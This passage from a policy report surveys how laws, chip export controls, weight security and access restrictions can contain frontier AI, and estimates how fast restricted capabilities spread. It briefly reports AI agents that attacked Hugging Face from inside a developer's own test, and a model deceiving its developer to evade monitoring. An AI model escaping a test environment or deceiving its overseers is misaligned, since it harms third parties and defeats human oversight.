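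That interpretation suits the Commission, but a court may reject it. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in does not easily fit that definition. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company later sold the model, because the systemic-risk duties cover a model's whole life from its first large training run. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

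On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the matter as an investigation, but Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step. The Commission's publicly reported actions against model providers up to early December were requests for information, with no fine or order to withdraw a model.

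### Companies: California, New York and the wider case

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a model threshold with a test of company size. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Caputo recalls. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

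Heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Each breach can cost them up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025, A6453-B, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models. Wang and colleagues criticise the bill for defining AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly about generative AI.

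Amendments completed in March 2026 removed the ban on deployment and brought the Act close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and has created an office within its financial regulator to oversee them. Developers have had to register since November 2026, but the state cannot enforce most of their duties until the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

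A more thorough company-based law would drop the model threshold and regulate, for example, any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. Much of the risk depends on things that a model's size does not measure, such as how well the company guards its weights, what its agents can reach during tests and whether employees can safely report a problem. A spending trigger would also keep working if developers moved from larger training runs to longer reasoning, and it would not cover universities and small firms. The Hugging Face attack strengthens this case because it began inside a developer's own test, the setting for which rules tied to a model's release are least suited.

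The wording of the duties still matters. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A repeat of the July attack would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model having deceived its developer to evade monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Company-based rules also miss small developers and people who modify open-weight models. A start-up with rich investors and few customers escapes SB 53's heavier duties. A small team that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and removes its safeguards is not a frontier developer, because its own training uses very little computation. Supporters can reply that the most dangerous abilities appear first in a few wealthy companies. That is a good argument if the aim is to watch the frontier, but a poor one if the aim is to keep a fixed capability,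 such as help with biological weapons, away from everyone, because that capability later becomes cheap enough for companies the law doesn't cover.

### Capabilities as the trigger

Since the concern is what a model can do, a law could define the models it covers by their abilities. A rule might apply to any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, regardless of who built the model or how much computation they used. The same test would then apply to all the variations on the 8 × 10^24 model.

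The test is hard to carry out. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can check a hiring or lending model against known outcomes, within a limited set of inputs, and that other evaluators can repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single task to check and no limit on its inputs, and standard benchmark questions are often quite unlike the tasks people give it. A model may also fail a test only because the tester allowed too little reasoning time or supplied the wrong tools.

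Developers can't test a model's capabilities before it exists, but they can estimate its training compute in advance. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding who has to run tests than for deciding how dangerous a model is. The AI Act partly works this way, since it requires developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. However, it still defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, without specifying any particular ability.

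### Agents built from several models

Suppose a start-up sells an agent that uses one company's model to plan, an open-weight model to write code and a third model to check the results. The agent may manage tasks that none of the three could complete alone. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer who merges the weights of several models must add up the computation used to create them. The guidelines do not require this when separate models only exchange messages, so the computation counted does not reflect what the models can do together. For this reason, Caputo thought the Act's reliance on the word "model" was becoming a liability as systems and agents became significant sources of risk.

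Other definitions treat the agent differently. The EU's use tiers cover it if a customer uses it to screen job applicants, but much less in them applies to an agent for general office work. SB 53 binds any of the model makers that are large enough, but not the start-up, because it has not trained a model. China's measures would apply to the start-up if it offered the agent to the public there. A capability test could examine the agent as a whole, although the result might be out of date as soon as the start-up swapped one model for another.

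Company-based rules work best when one company controls every part of a system. All the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so it was clear which company was responsible. If three suppliers and a start-up had each contributed a part, each could have blamed the others. Regulators also depend on companies to report what happened, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

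### How much of this is containment?

As containment, these laws go only part of the way:

| Regime | Main trigger | Who must comply | Power to block or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU use tiers | A listed use | Providers and users of the system | Outright bans on some uses |
| EU model chapter | 10^23 FLOP as a guide; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Providers on the EU market, wherever they are based | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
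| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Companies that train the models | None over release |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Companies that train the models | None over release |
| China's Interim Measures | A generative service for the mainland public | The service provider | Authorities can hold up or suspend a service |

The two American laws mainly require disclosure. A developer can lawfully release a dangerous model if it publishes the required documents, describes the risks truthfully and reports what goes wrong. These disclosures would still help a government that might want to restrict AI later, because it would know which companies to approach and what had already gone wrong.

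China comes closest to requiring permission in advance, but only for public services, not for training or possessing a model. The EU generally allows release without prior approval and can intervene afterwards, but only in the European market. A provider can exclude the EU from distribution and continue elsewhere, and a model that escapes from a test in California could attack a European website without being on sale in Europe.

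Recall is also weakest against open-weight models. An order can take the weights off the official download page, but it can't retrieve existing copies.

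## Controls on chips, model files and access

A developer needs chips to train a model, stores the finished model as a file, and usually lets customers reach it over the internet. Governments and companies can intervene at each point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation policy based on these three points, modelled on controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

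Their policy has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers, which is mainly a job for governments and chip sellers. Information security means protecting a model's weights, and the research behind them, from thieves and leakers, which is mostly the developer's job. AI security covers safeguards on the finished system, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and checking who its customers are, to stop anyone from using it to make a biological weapon.

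Hendrycks and colleagues direct these measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival superpowers. US chip policy, however, mostly targets China. Leakage matters less for that purpose, because ten thousand smuggled chips would add little to China's total, whereas a terrorist group could do a great deal with them.

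### Why chips are a choke point

A handful of companies control the hardest steps in making AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The factories need specialised machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the equipment that prints the finest circuits. A country that wants to make its own advanced chips has to find a substitute for each of these suppliers.

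The United States applies its export controls abroad by claiming jurisdiction over goods that companies make in other countries with American technology. A factory in Taiwan that uses American tools may therefore need a licence from the US Commerce Department before shipping certain chips to China. A December 2024 rule extended this jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

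This control also depends on allies. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

### US export controls since 2022

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department tightened the technical definition, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains. Each chip is scored on "total processing performance", based on how many operations it carries out per second and how many bits each operation handles. The strictest category covers chips that score 4,800 or more. It also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if they pack that performance into a small enough area,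 because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then reportedly barred Chinese companies from buying it, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

President Biden tried to extend licensing to the whole world with his AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which included limits on how many advanced chips could go to particular countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

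In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. AFP put it about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. The following month the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began considering applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the chips incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the country. Applicants must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

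Beijing turned out to be a larger obstacle than Washington to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the family that includes the H200 in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why. About 600,000 H200s were then sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

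Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). These figures suggest that Chinese buyers increasingly rely on suppliers whose sales Washington cannot easily block. They do not show that Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's, because the US and Chinese governments have both partly closed the market to Nvidia.

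### Smuggled and rented chips

In December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that a network had tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. The network allegedly used a Houston company and several American warehouses, where it replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan" (Savov, 2025, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

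Enforcement can be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024, and inspected its premises in June 2025. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments in November 2026 announced no charges against the company. ETV Bharat reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. The United States depends on critical minerals from China, which could restrict those exports in response to strict enforcement.

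Renting was probably a bigger gap in the chip controls than smuggling. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

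National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to the wording of the October 2023 rule. The rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention chips that would be used to sell computing power to such an entity. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves.

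A November 2026 rule extended the controls to rented chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share computing work count together towards the limit. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and exporters must investigate if a data centre will not identify its customers. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore,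 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

A cluster of 750 chips is small for frontier training. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the cluster needs a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. It would reach 10^23 in about four days. The limit could therefore considerably slow the training of the largest models in rented data centres, while still leaving ample computing power to train smaller models or run existing ones.

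The rule is harder to police than a ban on shipments, because officials also have to learn who is using the chips and for what. For example, the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which can run on the same chips as a language model, so a customer could claim to be recommending videos while training a model that isn't exempt.

The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill, passed by the House of Representatives, to extend its authority to remote access. It now claims that the 2023 rule prohibited such renting all along.

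Hendrycks and colleagues would supplement export controls with controls on the chips themselves, though they do not expect these to be perfectly secure. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and could shut down if it were in the wrong country. This might catch a smuggled chip but not a rented one, which stays in the country it is licensed for. A chip that connected only to approved chips would do more to limit rented clusters, but someone would still have to check who was using them.

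### Stolen and copied models

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to give access only to employees who need it, screen their staff, and use several layers of defence so that one failure does not expose the weights. They also want governments to share their knowledge of hackers' methods with developers.

The paper finds it implausible that companies could protect their model weights from a superpower. Closing every route for espionage could take years and would mean removing many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. The paper proposes a more modest goal of keeping weights from well-resourced terrorist groups and from insiders who would publish them on principle. It also proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist, because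 nobody can recall weights after their release.

American export law briefly covered model files. The AI Diffusion Rule placed controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but the government never enforced the rule.

Guarding a model's file does not prevent distillation, because a competitor can collect the model's answers in bulk through ordinary customer accounts and train its own model on them. The competitor still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and can learn only what the answers reveal. A developer can look for customers who send unusually large or systematic batches of questions, but a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts that each appear to belong to a normal business. Identity checks make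 this harder. Restricting the model to very few users is more effective, but gives up most of its commercial value.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, in this way, mainly because it feared what hackers would do with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its broader skill at understanding and changing software. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

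Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The model could also combine flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos produced working exploits on its own 72.4% of the time, while the company's earlier Opus 4.6 almost never did.

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to defensive use by Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The independent software developer Simon Willison found the restriction reasonable (Willison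 (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from Anthropic, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. The slow part was now verifying, reporting and repairing each one, which people had to do. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

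Outsiders can count only the repairs made to open-source software. The table's May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and its November figures come from Anthropic (2026), whose running count includes flaws found with other Claude models.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws disclosed | Projects affected | Known to be patched | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
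| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled while the backlog tripled. These figures leave out what partners fixed in their own products, so they understate the project's benefits by an unknown amount. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Some secrecy is unavoidable because publicly describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but Anthropic could publish how many flaws its partners had repaired without saying where they were.

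### Who got access and who had to wait

US authorities and some American banks got early access to Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it soon after the announcement. Most European agencies learned little about it. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies that POLITICO contacted, only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and that agency had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

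The European Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so it had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. After weeks without progress, officials flew to San Francisco in late May to ask in person. Within days, Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Give EU's Cybersecurity Agency Access To Mythos* reported. The two sides then spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model.

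Meanwhile, access widened elsewhere. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that limited its answers on cybersecurity. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to Glasswing participants.

Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for its customers to comply (NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026)). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards (Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the vulnerabilities officials demonstrated "minor" and the order a misunderstanding.

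The White House later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic had announced the preview. Neither ENISA nor the British institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

### OpenAI's tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

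In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The widely available version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. ENISA has also been testing Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

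Anthropic took a similar approach when it released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5. Restricting functions sacrifices much less than withholding a whole model, because people can still use the model to write reports or analyse data. But the safeguards have to distinguish attackers from defenders, who often ask for the same thing. A request to find a flaw in a program could come from its maintainer or from someone planning to break into it. Identity checks help if approved users keep their accounts secure.

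The safeguards also have to withstand people who try to trick the model. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. That is strong protection against a lone amateur but weaker against a large group, because one person who finds a method can share it with the rest. The American order against Fable 5 arose from this kind of concern.

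### Time gained and power concentrated

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months before the public could use a related model with safeguards, and longer before it could use one without them. Some of that time was clearly useful, since a repair to widely used software can protect millions of people. But extra time helps only if defenders can fix flaws as fast as they are found, and the open-source backlog suggests that many could not. More money for maintainers might have achieved as much as a longer restriction.

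The restriction also let one company, Anthropic, decide who could protect themselves first. Most of its launch partners were large American companies, and several, including Amazon and Google, were investors in Anthropic. Smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic reduced this unfairness by reporting flaws to open-source projects and allowing partners to share their findings with outsiders. Even so, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that companies were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called for disclosure rules and oversight.

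Leaving the decision about access to a government would not necessarily make it fairer. In June the US government decided by nationality, and foreign organisations that had built their defences around the model lost access at short notice. A European regulator would have had different priorities and might also have favoured its own companies.

Anthropic had a strong case for restricting Mythos Preview at first, because it could widen access later but could not undo attacks. The case for letting Anthropic choose the users was much weaker. An outside body could have set public criteria, heard appeals from organisations that Anthropic turned away, and reviewed the restriction every few months, all without releasing the model to everyone.

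### What these controls assume about AI

Chip controls regulate AI through quantities that officials can count. This works reasonably well for chips shipped across a border, but less well for computing time rented on someone else's machines. It will also work less well as training methods improve, because the limit of 12 million units is fixed, as is the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

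Access controls limit who can use an AI service and how. The company that runs the service can refuse, monitor and cut off customers, as long as nobody else has the weights. But controls on customers do little to confine the model itself. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already inside OpenAI's systems. These controls also offer no protection if an attacker can get similar help from another developer or from an open-weight model. How long a restriction like Project Glasswing can protect people therefore depends largely on how soon others match the restricted model.

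## How fast a restricted capability becomes widely available

How long a restriction can last depends on its purpose, and Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are most capable at the time, as when a government wants to know how quickly companies are approaching human-level AI. A fixed-capability target concerns a specific level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

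Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but once a developer has reached a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. An authority that monitors the largest training runs can therefore track the frontier for as long as frontier models stay expensive. It loses track of any given capability once smaller runs can produce it. Toner counts AI-assisted biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure among the threats that require only a fixed level of capability, so she rejects indefinite nonproliferation as a defence against misuse.

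Some people reply that only the newest models matter, because defenders can use them against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. It is more plausible for software, where a newer model may find a flaw first, than for disease, where a vaccine still has to go through trials and reach patients. Even with software, people have to fix the flaws, which was the slow part of Project Glasswing.

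### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that a capability first costs C0 to produce, and that the cost of matching it falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C0/r^t. Let C1 be the cost at which control fails because too many people can afford the capability. Setting C0/r^t equal to C1 and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(r)

Suppose a capability first costs $100 million, and control fails once matching it costs $100,000. If r is 6, the cost of matching it falls to about $16.7 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $460,000 after three. It drops below $100,000 shortly before the end of the fourth year. The table shows how long the cost takes to fall from $100 million to $100,000, and to two higher levels, at different rates of decline.

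| Yearly factor of decline (r) | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the initial cost, so a capability that first costs $1 billion instead of $100 million stays out of reach only 1.3 years longer if r is 6. The rate at which the cost falls matters more. Cutting r from 16 to 3 would add almost four years, so keeping training methods secret might delay wide access longer than a high initial cost does.

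The same arithmetic applies to compute thresholds. If r is 6, a model trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations can be matched with 10^23 operations about two and a half years later. The later model would be just as capable but would barely count as a general-purpose model under the EU's guidelines.

The model is crude because it assumes that the rate of decline is constant and that anyone with enough money has the skill and the chips. It also equates cost with computation, although cheaper chips would shorten the wait and the cost of skilled staff and failed experiments would lengthen it.

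### Why published weights shorten the wait

The formula applies when everyone who wants the capability has to train a model. If a developer publishes the weights, everyone else can skip that step. The cost of training then has to fall only to what the best-funded developer willing to publish can pay, which may be far more than a criminal group could afford.

With $25 million to spend, that developer could afford the $100 million capability after 15 months if r is 3, nine months if r is 6 and six months if r is 16.

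Past cases fit this range reasonably well. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up.

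### How fast training costs fall

Nobody can observe r directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated it from test results. They used 1,324 scores by 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In their statistical model, a score depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. This let them put all the AI models on a single scale, even those that had never taken the same test.

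They then assumed that ability = k × log(training compute) + b, where k measures how much ability rises with compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

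That figure rests on twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations imply a yearly factor of 4 or 5, and the third implies 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no decline, to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

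A more direct method gave a higher estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, it tracks the least computation any model had needed to reach that level, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a 20-fold decline, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

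MIRI's post includes models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded known examples of such models from their main estimate. MIRI's choice is better for studying spread, because someone seeking a restricted capability does not care whether a stronger model helped produce it. But MIRI's method uses the most efficient model at each level, so a single mistaken estimate of computation can distort the trend. The method also leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer.

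In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable because its estimates for different levels of ability ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×. The critic added that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Even so, their predictions were fairly close. The author predicted that the training compute needed to reach one level of ability would fall 20-fold by September 2026, and the critic predicted about a 13-fold fall.

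Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that the decline is fast, several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. But it warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, developers might slow the decline somewhat by making their models' outputs harder to collect for training.

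Two models in a table from Epoch AI illustrate the decline in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 142 on Epoch's capabilities index. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released ten months later, scores 145. It took an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a seventh as many and well below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

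### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. Scores for individual models are less certain than these averages suggest. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152 in April 2026, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

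Averages over many abilities may be a poor guide to a particular dangerous one. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

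The institute also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company's systems, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders an attacker might meet in a real company. In its tests of models from most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

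Other evaluators tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers both hacking and general ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared scores on a public index. The estimated lag for this one model ranges from just over three months to almost seven:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
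|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

More recent figures fall in a similar range. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, a September report by Mozilla, which advocates open models, put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. The October figure does not mean that the gap had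 widened since July, because Epoch and the British institute use different tests.

These lags may not predict when an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. A lag of four to seven months gives a date between August and November, but the British institute warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests. An open-weight model could be four months behind in hacking and much further behind, or hardly behind at all, in helping someone make a pathogen.

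### Equal scores and equal ability

A model that matches a closed model on a benchmark may not match it in practice. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on a public test of graduate-level science questions. But on CAISI's private test of translating programs from one programming language into another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2. Developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen, and a private test can also be hard enough to separate models that all get nearly full marks on public ones.

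This seems to be a general pattern. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One benchmark in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack.

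The objection is sound but changes the timescale only modestly. If public benchmarks understate the lag by half, four months becomes eight. A model can also be dangerous before it equals the frontier. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes GLM-5.3 working out how to attack Firefox from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

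### The hardware needed to run a model

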